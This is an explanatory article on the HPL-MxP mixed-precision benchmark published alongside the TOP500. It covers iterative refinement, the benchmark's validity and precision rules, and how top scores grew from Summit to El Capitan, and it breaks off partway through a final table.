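# HPL-MxP: the mixed-precision supercomputer benchmark published with the TOP500

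## What is HPL-MxP, and why was it created?

HPL-MxP is a benchmark that measures how fast a supercomputer solves one very large system of linear equations. The machine may do most of the arithmetic in low precision, as machine-learning software does, but the answer must be as accurate as one computed in 64-bit arithmetic. "MxP" stands for mixed precision. The result is given in floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is an addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that may have a fractional part.

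El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, held the top HPL-MxP score in June 2026, at 16.7 exaflop/s, or 16.7 billion billion operations per second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). It reached 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL (High Performance Linpack), an older benchmark that does the same kind of calculation entirely in 64 bits. Both benchmarks require the same accuracy in the final answer. The ninefold difference comes mostly from using fewer bits per number during the HPL-MxP calculation.

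### Number formats

Computers store numbers with a fractional part in a version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the significant digits, and the rest hold an exponent that fixes where the point goes. Extra digit bits give finer resolution, while extra exponent bits give a wider range between the smallest and the largest number that will fit. The formats that matter for HPL-MxP divide their bits like this:

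| Format | Exponent bits | Digit bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 16 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (two variants) | 4 or 5 | 3 or 2 | 1 | 448 or 57,344 |

BF16 and FP16 are both 16-bit formats. BF16 keeps the range of FP32, which is wider than FP16's, but has fewer digits of precision.

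A climate model might store the temperature of a patch of air as 300 kelvin. In FP16, the nearest other values it can store are 299.75 and 300.25. If one step of the simulation warms the air by 0.1 kelvin, the sum rounds back to 300, so the stored temperature is unchanged even after a thousand such steps. The gap between neighbouring values at 300 is about 0.00003 kelvin in FP32 and less than a tenth of a trillionth of a kelvin in FP64.

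Simulations are prone to this problem because they feed the output of each step into the next, sometimes millions of times, and because they often subtract nearly equal numbers, which cancels the leading digits and leaves mostly rounding error. Mallikarjun Shankar of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, quoted in insideHPC's *Double Precision CPUs vs Single Precision GPUs* (2021), described a simulation as an attempt to represent the world as precisely as possible, which is why researchers want all 64 bits. Some seismic processing, however, has long run in FP32, and the HPL-MxP website says only that the models behind physical simulation require 64-bit accuracy "for the most part".

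Neural networks can tolerate more rounding error. A network that classifies an image computes a score for each possible label and picks the highest, so an error in the third digit of a score usually doesn't change which label it picks. Each score is also a sum over thousands of products, whose rounding errors tend to cancel. Training is already noisy because each adjustment to the network is based on a small sample of the data, so a little more noise from rounding does limited harm. This tolerance has limits, so hardware that multiplies in 16 bits commonly adds up the products in 32, because a long running total loses small contributions in the same way as the temperature above.

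### HPL and the TOP500

A system of linear equations is a set of equations such as 2x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, which are both true when x = 2 and y = 1. HPL generates such a system with random coefficients and, on the largest machines, millions of unknowns. The system is dense, meaning practically every equation involves every unknown. A system with ten million unknowns has 100 trillion coefficients, which fill 800 terabytes of memory in FP64. The machine solves the system, and HPL checks the answer. The score is the standard number of operations for a problem of that size divided by the time taken. HPL's rules require FP64 arithmetic throughout.

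OLCF, the computing facility at Oak Ridge, traces the HPL benchmark to 1979 and to Jack Dongarra, who is also credited with HPL-MxP. The TOP500's compilers produced their first list for a small conference in Germany in June 1993 and have published a new edition every June and November since. Each edition ranks 500 machines solely by HPL score.

HPL's single score allows comparison between machines of quite different design, and across more than thirty years, but it measures only part of a machine's performance. Solving dense equations involves a great deal of arithmetic for each number fetched from memory, so machines that calculate fast can score well even if they move data slowly. HPCwire (2022) reported Dongarra's estimate that machines usually reach 70 to 85 percent of their theoretical peak on HPL. On HPCG, a companion benchmark that depends on data movement, the Frontier supercomputer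 at Oak Ridge reached 0.8 percent. HPL-MxP measures a strength that HPL leaves out, which is the speed a machine can gain by doing some of its arithmetic at lower precision.

### Hardware outside HPL's reach

That strength comes from matrix units, circuits that multiply small matrices very fast in low precision. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so from about 2017 chip makers gave more and more of their processors' area to these circuits. The silicon needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so an FP16 multiplier can be a small fraction of the size of an FP64 one, and many more fit on a chip. A connection can also carry four FP16 values in the time it takes to carry one FP64 value. And because a matrix multiplication uses each input several times, the unit can do many calculations on little data.

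The resulting gap was large from the start. In The Next Platform in December 2019, Michael Feldman compared the two speeds of NVIDIA's V100, then the company's fastest processor. Its matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, could perform up to 130 trillion operations per second on a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. In FP64, the chip reached 8.2 trillion, less than a fifteenth as many.

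Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that led the TOP500 at the time, shows what this meant for the ranking. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) gives it 4,356 nodes with six V100s each, or 26,136 chips. At 130 trillion operations apiece, they had a theoretical low-precision speed of about 3.4 exaflop/s. Summit's HPL score was 148.6 petaflop/s, less than a twentieth of that. A theoretical peak is not a fair match for a measured score, and no real program would have reached 3.4 exaflop/s. Even so, a large part of what Oak Ridge had bought contributed nothing to Summit's place on the list, because HPL's rules shut out the 16-bit arithmetic that the tensor cores were built for. (Some later chips have matrix units with an FP64 mode as well, and HPL can use that. Their low-precision modes remain out of bounds.)

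More recently, FP64 and low-precision speeds have begun to move in opposite directions. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell processors are slower in FP64 than the previous Hopper generation. A comparison based only on FP64 speed would make Blackwell look like a step backwards, although NVIDIA designed it to be much faster at the low-precision work that most of its customers want.

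### From a shortcut to a benchmark

HPL-MxP uses iterative refinement, a procedure numerical analysts have known since the 1960s: solve the equations, measure how far the solution is from satisfying them, solve again for a correction, and repeat. Analysts originally used it to improve answers that were already good. In 2006 Julie Langou, Julien Langou, Piotr Luszczek, Dongarra and two colleagues instead used it to recover accuracy they had deliberately given up. They did the most computationally demanding step, the LU factorization that splits the matrix into two triangular ones, in 32-bit arithmetic, then used refinement to restore the lost digits. Dongarra and Luszczek recount that the aim was speed, since most processors of the day ran about twice as fast in FP32 as in FP64.

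But the method worked only for well-conditioned systems, where a small change to the coefficients produces only a small change in the solution. In a badly conditioned system, the low-precision errors grow so much that the corrections stall or diverge. In 2017, Erin Carson and Nicholas Higham loosened this restriction by replacing the simple correction step with GMRES, a more robust iterative solver. Their change became important later, because conditioning becomes a problem sooner when the factorization keeps fewer digits.

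By then 16-bit hardware had raised the possible speedup well above a factor of two. Luszczek, Dongarra and two co-authors published a conference paper in 2017 whose title already described a move towards a benchmark for half-precision (FP16) arithmetic. In 2018 Azzam Haidar, Stanimire Tomov, Dongarra and Higham demonstrated the whole scheme on tensor cores, with factorization in FP16 and refinement back to 64-bit accuracy. According to The Next Platform, the method made equation solvers of the kind engineers use run 1.7 to 4 times as fast in tests. This gain was useful but far below the fifteenfold difference in raw chip speed, because part of the calculation has to stay in higher precision and the program must spend time scaling down values that exceed FP16's ceiling of 65,504.

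The method became a benchmark within a year. At ISC 2019, a supercomputing conference held each summer in Germany, Dongarra, Luszczek and Haidar of the University of Tennessee proposed the benchmark, then called HPL-AI. According to OLCF, they also submitted the first entry, a run on Summit at about 450 petaflop/s, three times its HPL score. Later that year they released a reference implementation, a plain working version of the program that others could study and tune for their own machines.

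Accounts of the benchmark's purpose differ slightly. In 2019 Dongarra said that processors could now do 16-bit as well as 32-bit and 64-bit operations, and that it was worth finding out how far scientific computing could exploit this. He named climate modelling and quantum chromodynamics, the physics of quarks, as fields that might benefit. TOP500 similarly presents HPL-MxP as a demonstration that mixed precision can be much faster than using 64-bit precision throughout, and just as accurate. The aim stated on the HPL-MxP website is broader, to highlight the convergence of high-performance computing and artificial intelligence, and Dongarra and Luszczek describe a unified framework for testing hardware capabilities relevant to both.

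Every valid run meets the narrower purpose, because the run is itself the demonstration. The broader purpose is harder to meet, because the benchmark uses the same hardware as AI work but never trains or runs a neural network. In *HPL MxP*, Glenn Lockwood, a critic of the benchmark, calls it essentially a measurement of tensor-core speed.

### The change of name

"HPL-AI" was therefore a misleading name from the beginning, and Feldman's 2019 article explained early on that the benchmark does not use AI to guess at the solution. Even institutions that ran it were inconsistent about what "AI" stood for. OLCF's *Charting the New Frontier* (2022) expanded it as "Accelerator Introspection".

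The benchmark's name changed from HPL-AI to HPL-MxP in November 2022. TOP500's page for June 2022 uses the old name, and its November page uses the new one, with the old name in brackets. insideHPC's *TOP500 Frontier Maintains Big Lead* (2022) reported that TOP500 announced the change at that month's SC22 conference in Dallas. None of these sources gives a reason. The most likely reason is that "mixed precision" describes what the program does and "AI" does not, but that is a guess. The address of the benchmark's website still uses the old name.

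### Its standing beside the TOP500

HPL-MxP results appear in a separate table on the page that accompanies each TOP500 list. The table gives each machine's HPL-MxP score, HPL score, TOP500 rank, and "speedup", which is the HPL-MxP score divided by the HPL score. It listed five machines in November 2022 and ten in June 2026.

A machine's HPL-MxP score has no effect on its TOP500 position. In June 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place with 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, but it ranked fourth on HPL-MxP. El Capitan ranked first on HPL-MxP and second on the TOP500. Both machines kept their TOP500 positions in November 2026, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported.

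Entry is voluntary, so the HPL-MxP table ranks only machines whose owners chose to take part. Microsoft's Eagle was seventh on the TOP500 in June 2026 with 561 petaflop/s, and its NVIDIA H100 processors have fast matrix units, but it is not among the ten machines in the table. The lowest score in the table was 2.0 exaflop/s, less than four times Eagle's HPL result. ABCI 3.0, a Japanese machine with closely related NVIDIA chips, scored at least eight times its own HPL result, so Eagle would very probably have made the table if Microsoft had submitted a run.

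## How can 16-bit arithmetic give a 64-bit answer, and how is the score calculated?

HPL-MxP uses 16-bit arithmetic to find a rough solution and FP64 arithmetic to correct it. The correction adds little work because checking a solution takes far fewer operations than finding one. To check a proposed solution with n unknowns, the machine multiplies it by the matrix and compares the result with the right-hand side of the equations, which takes about 2n² operations. Solving the system takes about (2/3)n³ operations, which for ten million unknowns is more than three million times as many as checking.

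The equation 3x = 1 shows how the correction works. Suppose a machine that keeps only three digits approximates division by 3 by multiplying by 0.333. Its first answer is 0.333. With more digits, 3 × 0.333 is 0.999, which is 0.001 short of 1. Multiplying that shortfall by 0.333 gives a correction of 0.000333, and the answer becomes 0.333333. The next shortfall is 0.000001, and the next answer is 0.333333333. Each round adds three correct digits, even though the rough inverse stays at 0.333. Only the shortfall, which numerical analysts call the residual, and the running answer need the extra digits.

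### From the matrix to the solution

The program generates a random matrix A and a right-hand side b, then solves Ax = b for x. If some values would not fit the range of the low-precision format, the program scales them before solving and undoes the scaling at the end.

LU factorization records the elimination of variables from a system of equations in two matrices. In the system 2x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, subtracting half of the first equation from the second removes x and leaves −1.5y = −1.5, so y = 1 and x = 2. The upper triangular matrix U holds the coefficients that remain, and the lower triangular matrix L holds the multiplier, one half. With L and U, the machine can solve the same equations for any other right-hand side by substitution, in about 2n² operations. L and U serve the same purpose as 0.333 did for the single equation.

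The program factorizes a large matrix one narrow strip of columns at a time, using each result to update everything below and to the right of the strip before moving on. These updates are matrix multiplications, and they account for nearly all the operations. HPL-MxP's *Rules* allow a program to process the strips in 32-bit arithmetic and do the updates in 16-bit, adding up the products in 32-bit. Matrix units are fastest at this kind of multiplication.

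Substitution with the rough L and U gives a first solution. GMRES then improves it in FP64, using L and U as its preconditioner. Dongarra and Luszczek expect a handful of iterations to be enough. The machine has to compute the residual with the original FP64 matrix, not its rounded copy, but it need not keep both in memory because it can regenerate the random entries.

### Why GMRES copes with harder matrices

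In the simple correction used for 3x = 1, every round multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − 3 × 0.333, or 0.001. A less accurate rough inverse can make this factor larger than 1 in absolute value, so that the error grows. With 0.7 in place of 0.333, the factor is −1.1, and the successive answers, 0.7, −0.07 and 0.777, get further and further from one third.

With a matrix, the factor becomes I − MA, where I is the identity matrix and M is the rough inverse that L and U provide. The corrections diverge if this matrix stretches the error in even one direction. The risk depends on the condition number of A, the usual measure of how badly conditioned a matrix is. As a rule of thumb, simple refinement is safe if the condition number times the format's relative rounding error is below 1. The limit on the condition number is therefore about 17 million when the factorization uses FP32, about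 2,000 with FP16 and 256 with BF16.

GMRES uses the same rough inverse but adjusts the size of the correction. After the poor first answer of 0.7, the proposed correction is −0.77, which would change 3x by −2.31 when the change needed is −1.1. GMRES multiplies the correction by 1.1/2.31 and reaches one third in a single step. With many unknowns, it keeps all the directions it has tried and picks the combination that leaves the smallest residual. The residual it minimises cannot grow from one step to the next, so a few directions in which L and U are badly wrong add some steps but don't make the run fail.

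Carson and Higham published a paper on this combination in 2017. Their 2018 paper extended the analysis of refinement to three precisions, so that the factorization, the solution and the residual can each use a different one. Dongarra and Luszczek base their recommendation of GMRES on these two papers. They also warn that GMRES can stall if a program lowers one of the precisions too far.

### What makes a run valid

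HPL-MxP takes its accuracy test from HPL. After the solver finishes, the program computes the backward error:

‖Ax − b‖ / [(‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n × ε]

The double bars mean the largest absolute value of any entry for a vector, and the largest sum of absolute values in any row for the matrix. The top line is the residual, the bracketed sum sets the scale of the problem, and ε is the rounding error of FP64, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. A run is invalid if the result is above 16.

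Because the formula divides by n, the permitted residual grows with the size of the problem. Aurora, an Intel-built machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, solved a system of 57.7 million unknowns for its HPL-MxP entry. At that size, a solution passes if its residual is below about one ten-millionth of the scale of the problem. "64-bit accuracy" therefore means passing HPL's test, which does not require sixteen correct digits. The error can be far below the limit. SCC25's *HPL-MXP rules and validation*, a guide for teams in a 2025 cluster competition, includes a sample output with a backward error of 0.00056 for a small system of 258,048 unknowns.

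A run fails if refinement takes more than 50 iterations. The factorization must use the standard (2/3)n³ operations, apart from terms of order n². This excludes methods that reduce the amount of arithmetic, such as Strassen's fast matrix multiplication. The total time includes any scaling but not the final accuracy check.

### A matrix that needs no pivoting

LU factorization divides by an entry on the matrix's diagonal, the pivot, at every step. A very small pivot can make the answer badly wrong. For example, the equations 0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2 have a solution in which x and y are both very close to 1. A computer that keeps three significant digits and uses 0.0001 as the pivot subtracts 10,000 times the first equation from the second. It gets −9,999y = −9,998, rounds both sides to −10,000, and finds y = 1. Putting this back into the first equation gives x = 0. If the computer swaps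 the two equations first, it gets x = 1 and y = 1.

HPL makes such swaps throughout its run. They are slow on a supercomputer because, for each column, the machine has to find the largest remaining entry among rows spread over many nodes, then move rows across the network. HPL-MxP avoids the swaps by generating a matrix whose diagonal entries are already large enough. Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026) point out in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* that the lack of pivoting reduces communication between nodes. Part of a machine's speedup over HPL therefore comes from the easier matrix rather than from lower precision.

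The rule for the size of the diagonal entries has changed. In April 2024, it set each diagonal entry equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which makes the matrix diagonally dominant. If those other entries are random numbers between −1 and 1, their average absolute value is one half, so each diagonal entry is about n/2.

That is safe, but it makes the problem very easy. Each equation is mostly about one unknown, so dividing each entry of the right-hand side by the matching diagonal entry nearly solves the system without any factorization. The SCC25 output fits this pattern. A matrix that size would have diagonal entries of about 129,000, and the largest entry on the right-hand side is almost exactly 1. The largest entry in the solution is 0.0000078, or about 1/128,000.

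Dongarra and Luszczek object to diagonals of this kind in their 2025 paper. They consider a diagonal scaled by n acceptable for debugging but not for official results, partly because it makes the solution so predictable. The diagonal in the 2024 rules is about half as large, so the objection applies to it nearly as well. They also object that small entries underflow, becoming too small for the format to hold. At Aurora's size, dividing an entry of 1 by a diagonal entry of 29 million gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, while the smallest positive number in FP16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

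According to the 2025 paper, the matrix should need no pivoting in FP64 but still be hard for GMRES to solve without a preconditioner. On large matrices from one generator it describes, which has a smaller diagonal, GMRES alone took more than 700 iterations. The limit is 50, so a program can't skip the factorization on such a matrix.

Dongarra and Luszczek also solved random systems of up to 46,340 unknowns in FP64 without enlarging the diagonal, both with and without pivoting. Dropping pivoting made the residuals 100 to 1,000 times larger in the better cases and up to 100,000 times larger in the worst. With pivoting, the largest pivot the program chose was never much above the square root of n, so they suggest scaling the diagonal by about that amount. For Aurora's matrix, that would be about 7,600, compared with 29 million under the older rule. The tests are good evidence that the diagonal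 needs some enlargement, but weaker evidence for using the square root, because the published comparisons don't include matrices scaled that way and the largest system had less than a thousandth of Aurora's number of unknowns.

### The score

The score uses the same formula as HPL's:

[(2/3)n³ + (3/2)n²] / time

The operation count covers one LU factorization and one pair of substitutions. It excludes the operations spent on scaling and GMRES, although the time they take lowers the score. The formula does not depend on the precision of the operations. Lockwood interprets the result in terms of how much FP64 arithmetic the problem would have required. A score of 10 exaflop/s means that a machine working entirely in FP64 would have needed to sustain 10 exaflop/s to finish in the same time.

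Goto and colleagues give the problem sizes and scores for Aurora's two runs, from which the other figures here follow:

| | HPL | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns (n) | 28,773,888 | 57,693,696 |
| Bytes per matrix entry | 8 (FP64) | 2 (BF16) |
| Memory for the matrix | 6.62 petabytes | 6.66 petabytes |
| Operations counted | 1.59 × 10²² | 1.28 × 10²³ |
| Score | 1.012 exaflop/s | 11.64 exaflop/s |
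| Time | 4.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The two matrices take up almost the same amount of memory. Storing each entry in a quarter of the space let Aurora hold four times as many entries, and so twice as many unknowns. Doubling the number of unknowns multiplies the work by eight, and Aurora did that work in 70 percent of the time the HPL run took, which gives a speedup of 11.5. The HPL-MxP run used slightly more nodes, 9,500 against 9,234.

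Refinement adds very little to the operation count. Each GMRES step takes about 2n² operations to multiply the full matrix by a vector and about 2n² more to apply L and U, so k steps take about 4kn². That is 6k/n times the (2/3)n³ operations of the factorization. Even if Aurora had used all 50 permitted steps, refinement would have added about five operations for every million in the factorization.

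The iterative solver can take a much larger share of the time than of the operations. In the SCC25 sample, the score is 435 trillion operations per second, but it would have been 2,494 trillion without the solver. The solver therefore took about 83 percent of the time, while doing at most about 0.1 percent as many operations as the factorization. Each GMRES step reads the whole matrix but does little arithmetic with each entry, so memory and communication between processors limit its speed. The solver matters less on large machines, because if the number of nodes grows in proportion to the number of matrix entries, a refinement step takes about as long as before, while the factorization time grows in proportion to n. The score on the biggest machines therefore depends mainly on how fast they multiply matrices in low precision.

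### FP8 and the 16-bit minimum

This dependence is the basis of Lockwood's main objection. Matrix units that handle both formats typically run twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so switching to FP8 would nearly double a machine's score for the same problem, solved to the same accuracy. The score wouldn't fully double because part of the run doesn't speed up. For example, if FP16 multiplication took 90 percent of the time, making it twice as fast would raise the score by a factor of 1.8.

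The accuracy test doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to the final solution. Factors computed in FP8 are rougher and may need more GMRES steps, but up to 50 are allowed and they take little time on a large machine. A run that passes with FP8 has solved the system sooner, which is the purpose of mixed precision. But rough factors work unusually well for HPL-MxP's matrix, so a doubled score would be a poor guide to how the machine would handle an engineer's equations. It would also put the machine ahead of others whose owners had kept to 16 bits.

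The benchmark now has a minimum precision. Lockwood quotes the current rules page: "The lowest allowed precision is 16-bit floating-point". The April 2024 rules gave no minimum, but Dongarra and Luszczek's paper, dated 23 September 2025 and published in a journal in January 2026, requires at least FP16 for the factors. Its introduction still describes the precision as "likely 16-bit or lower", which suggests that the limit was fairly new. Lockwood says that FP8 entries began to appear around SC25, the supercomputing conference of November 2025, and that the rules changed in response. The minimum is older than that, but the website may have adopted it around then.

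The rule Lockwood quotes refers to the 16-bit format in the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. That format is FP16, and BF16 isn't part of the standard. But Aurora's BF16 result kept second place in June 2026, so TOP500 evidently counts BF16 as meeting the minimum.

### ABCI 3.0's two scores

The 16-bit minimum may also explain why TOP500's June 2026 table lists two scores for ABCI 3.0, which belongs to Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The scores are 2.368 and 1.216 exaflop/s, with speedups of 16.4 and 8.3, and TOP500 does not explain the difference. The machine's NVIDIA H200 chips support both FP8 and FP16, according to The Next Platform's *AIST Taps HPE and Nvidia for Next Gen AI Cloud Machine* (2024). The higher score is 1.95 times the lower, about what a switch from FP16 to FP8 would produce.

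The result from JUPITER Booster in Germany, which uses NVIDIA chips of the same Hopper generation, supports this. Its speedup is 7.9, close to ABCI 3.0's lower figure. According to Lockwood's *ABCI 3.0*, that machine's HPL run used 416 of its 766 nodes, each with eight H200s. If both HPL-MxP runs used the same 416 nodes, the scores work out to about 711 and 365 trillion operations per second per chip. JUPITER's core count implies about 23,500 chips, which gives a rate of 337 trillion per chip.

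More nodes could also explain the higher score, without a change of precision. If it came from all 766 nodes and the lower score from 416, the rates per chip would be similar, at 386 and 365 trillion operations per second. The core count in the table matches 416 nodes, but TOP500 may have copied it from the HPL entry. AIST's *ABCI 3.0* (2025) reports a score of 2.363 exaflop/s for June 2025 but doesn't give the precision or the number of nodes.

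Different precisions are still the more likely explanation. TOP500 would have had little reason to publish a second, lower score from a smaller run, but good reason to add a 16-bit score once the rules required one. If the precisions did differ, at least one FP8 result was on the list by June 2025, before the paper that set the minimum and five months before SC25. The June 2026 table still ranks ABCI 3.0 eighth on the higher score. Its lower score is well below those of LUMI in Finland and Fugaku in Japan, which rank ninth and tenth.

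## How did the scores grow from Summit to El Capitan?

The highest HPL-MxP score rose from 0.45 exaflop/s in June 2019 to 16.7 exaflop/s in June 2025, a factor of 37. Five machines have held first place, and most of them improved their scores later through better programs. All scores in this table are in exaflop/s:

| Machine | Took the lead | HPL-MxP score then | HPL score then | Highest HPL-MxP score | Main processors |
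|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2019 | 0.45 | 0.149 | 1.41 (by November 2021) | NVIDIA V100 GPUs |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | 1.42 | 0.416 | 2.00 (November 2020) | Fujitsu A64FX CPUs |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 6.86 | 1.102 | 11.4 (November 2024) | AMD MI250X GPUs |
| Aurora | May 2024 | 10.6 | 1.012 | 11.64 (November 2024) | Intel GPU Max |
| El Capitan | June 2025 | 16.7 | 1.742 | 16.7 (June 2025) | AMD MI300A |

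### Summit and Fugaku

Summit's first score was about 13 percent of its tensor cores' theoretical peak of 3.4 exaflop/s, which left a lot of room for a better program to raise it.

A year later Fugaku, at the RIKEN research institute in Kobe, became the first machine to score above 1 exaflop/s, without GPUs or matrix units. It has about 160,000 A64FX processors, according to *From Past to Future* (Shinjo, 2024), a presentation by the Fujitsu executive who led the machine's development. The A64FX is a 48-core CPU whose vector units apply one instruction to 512 bits of data at a time. That is enough for eight FP64 numbers or 32 FP16 numbers, so the processor calculates four times as fast in FP16. *High-Performance GMRES Multi-Precision Benchmark* (Yamazaki, Loe and colleagues, 2022) gives its peak speeds as 3.4 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 13.5 trillion in FP16.

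Fugaku's speedup over HPL was 4.5, slightly more than the ratio of its theoretical FP16 speed to its theoretical FP64 speed. It reached 82 percent of its theoretical FP64 speed on HPL and about 93 percent of its theoretical FP16 speed, or 2.0 exaflop/s, on HPL-MxP. It probably came closer to its theoretical speed on HPL-MxP because that benchmark needs no pivoting.

Shuhei Kudo, Keigo Nitadori, Takuya Ina and Toshiyuki Imamura wrote Fugaku's program. One of their techniques reduced the computation needed to recreate the FP64 matrix during refinement. They generated the matrix entries with a linear congruential generator, which takes the previous random number x, calculates ax + c and keeps the last 64 bits as the next number. Two steps give a²x + ac + c, which has the same form with different constants, so the program can combine steps into jumps of 2, 4, 8 and so on. With ten million unknowns,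 it can reach any entry of the matrix in at most 47 jumps. Each processor can therefore recreate the entries it needs without storing them or fetching them from another processor.

### One program for Summit and Frontier

Summit had reached 1.41 exaflop/s by November 2021, according to Yamazaki and colleagues' table for that month. Its HPL score had stayed at 0.149 exaflop/s since 2019, so the threefold rise in its mixed-precision score came almost entirely from software. The new program reached about 41 percent of the tensor cores' theoretical speed, up from 13 percent.

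*Climbing the Summit and Pushing the Frontier of Mixed Precision Benchmarks*, by Lu, Matheson and colleagues, describes the program that produced the 1.41 score. The Oak Ridge team started from Fugaku's code and rewrote it for GPUs. Summit has NVIDIA GPUs and its successor, Frontier, has AMD ones, so the team added a thin layer that calls NVIDIA's or AMD's math library, depending on the machine. This let the same program run on both.

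HPL programs often keep the matrix in CPU memory and send pieces to the GPUs. Lu and colleagues kept the whole matrix in GPU memory during the factorization, because low-precision arithmetic is so fast that the GPUs would otherwise wait for data. They stored it in FP32, which took up about 14 of the 16 gigabytes on each Summit GPU. The program factorized the strips in FP32 and did the updates in FP16, as the rules allow. The CPUs then did the refinement.

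The refinement was simpler than the one the benchmark's designers recommend. It started from a guess, computed by dividing each entry of the right-hand side by the matching diagonal entry of the matrix, then applied the simple correction step without GMRES. Both shortcuts rely on the matrix's large diagonal entries.

Most of the tuning concerned the width of the strips and the movement of data between processors:

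- Wider strips make the matrix multiplications more efficient, but they also increase the amount of slower FP32 work. The other processors may have to wait while one of them factorizes the block on the diagonal. The team therefore chose the narrowest strip that still gave acceptable speeds.
- The program starts preparing the next strip before it has finished updating the rest of the matrix with the current one. The GPUs can then continue multiplying while the network delivers the next strip.
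- The team also tested passing data from processor to processor in a ring, in place of a standard broadcast to all of them. A ring can deliver the data sooner to the processor that must start the next step, although the last processor may get it later.
- The position of each node's GPUs in the overall grid affects network traffic. In an example with six nodes of six GPUs, arranging each node's GPUs two by three instead of in a single line cut the data a node had to exchange from 2n² bytes to about 1.7n².

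The program reached 2.387 exaflop/s on about 40 percent of Frontier. At the same rate per node, the whole machine would have reached about 6 exaflop/s. Lu and colleagues found that AMD's matrix-multiplication library was fastest only for certain matrix sizes, and that its routine for the diagonal blocks was slower than they expected. They thought later versions would fix both problems.

Frontier's first full-system HPL-MxP score, in June 2022, was 6.86 exaflop/s. It rose to 7.94 in November 2022 and 9.95 in June 2023, when the machine's HPL score was 1.194, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2023). By November 2024, Frontier's HPL-MxP score was 11.4 and its HPL score was 1.353.

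The two stages of this rise probably had different causes. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the HPL-MxP score grew by 45 percent and the HPL score by only 8 percent, which suggests that the low-precision program and libraries improved. From then until November 2024, the HPL-MxP score grew by 15 percent and the HPL score by 13 percent. Something that helped both benchmarks, such as more working nodes or higher clock speeds, better explains that stage.

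### Aurora

Aurora took the lead in May 2024 with 10.6 exaflop/s on 9,234 of its 10,624 nodes. Each node has two Intel CPUs and six GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported in *AMD powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer* that Intel blamed hardware and cooling failures, operational errors and an unstable network for the nodes missing from Aurora's HPL run.

A fault in one node can end a run hours after it starts, and a short network delay can hold up thousands of processors waiting for the same result. Goto and colleagues describe how the team tested for slow nodes and bad links before large runs. One group communication step made every processor in a column wait for the slowest, so the team replaced it with direct messages between pairs of processors.

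Aurora's program stored the matrix in BF16, which takes half the space of the FP32 storage that Lu and colleagues used. The smaller entries left room for strips 1,536 columns wide, compared with 384 in Aurora's HPL run. In each update, the GPUs do about two operations on every remaining matrix entry for each column in the strip, so they did about 3,072 operations per entry fetched, up from 768, and spent less of their time waiting for memory. The wider strips also reduced the number of steps from about 75,000 to 38,000, even though the matrix had twice as many rows.

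On Aurora, the CPUs solve the triangular systems needed at each step, so wider strips gave them more work. In response, the team ran two processes per node instead of the six used for HPL, with each process controlling three GPUs. This left less network bandwidth for each GPU, but HPL-MxP could tolerate that because it communicates less than HPL.

In November 2024 Aurora scored 11.64 exaflop/s on 9,500 nodes. The clearest change was the use of matrix units built into the CPUs, which Intel calls AMX, for refinement and for factorizing the strips. The score rose by 9.8 percent. The extra nodes accounted for 2.9 percent, and speed per node rose by 6.7 percent, from 1.148 to 1.225 petaflop/s. Goto and colleagues call the per-node gain an upper bound on what the CPUs' matrix units contributed, because the state of the machine also differed between the two runs. They had too little time on the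 full machine to test one change at a time.

Aurora finished only 2 percent ahead of Frontier on that list. Goto and colleagues attribute the lead partly to BF16 storage and the CPUs' matrix units, but the extra nodes alone could have put Aurora ahead. At the same speed per node, 9,234 nodes would have scored about 11.3 exaflop/s, just below Frontier.

### El Capitan

El Capitan entered the TOP500 in first place in November 2024, but Aurora still led HPL-MxP on that list. El Capitan's HPL-MxP score of 16.7 exaflop/s dates from June 2025, when TOP500 also announced the machine's first HPCG result. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* reported that it entered the HPL-MxP and HPCG rankings at the same time, both in first place. AMD, which makes El Capitan's processors, also described the 16.7 exaflop/s score as a debut.

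Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists 11,136 nodes with four MI300A processors each, or 44,544 processors in total. An MI300A combines CPU and GPU circuits in one package with shared memory. This design avoids the copying between separate CPU and GPU memories that the programs for Frontier and Aurora had to do.

Livermore raised El Capitan's HPL score to 1.809 exaflop/s in November 2025, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), but its HPL-MxP score stayed at 16.7 exaflop/s. TOP500's June 2026 table still lists a speedup of 9.6, which is based on the old HPL score of 1.742 exaflop/s. With the newer score, the speedup would be 9.2.

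The score was very probably still the highest in November 2026. News reports on that month's list covered only HPL and HPCG, but those results make a new HPL-MxP leader unlikely. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news article on the list, reported that the ten fastest machines on HPL had not changed since June. The fastest newcomer was a South Korean machine in twelfth place with 0.343 exaflop/s. It uses the same kind of NVIDIA chip as JUPITER Booster, and a similar speedup of 7.9 would give it an HPL-MxP score of about 2.7 exaflop/s. A machine already on the list would have needed a much better run to take the lead. Aurora, in second place, would have needed a score more than 40 percent higher.

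### Bigger machines, faster chips and better programs

The 37-fold rise from Summit's first score to El Capitan's is the product of three smaller increases:

| Source of growth | Summit, 2019 | El Capitan, 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs or combined processors | 26,136 | 44,544 | 1.7 times |
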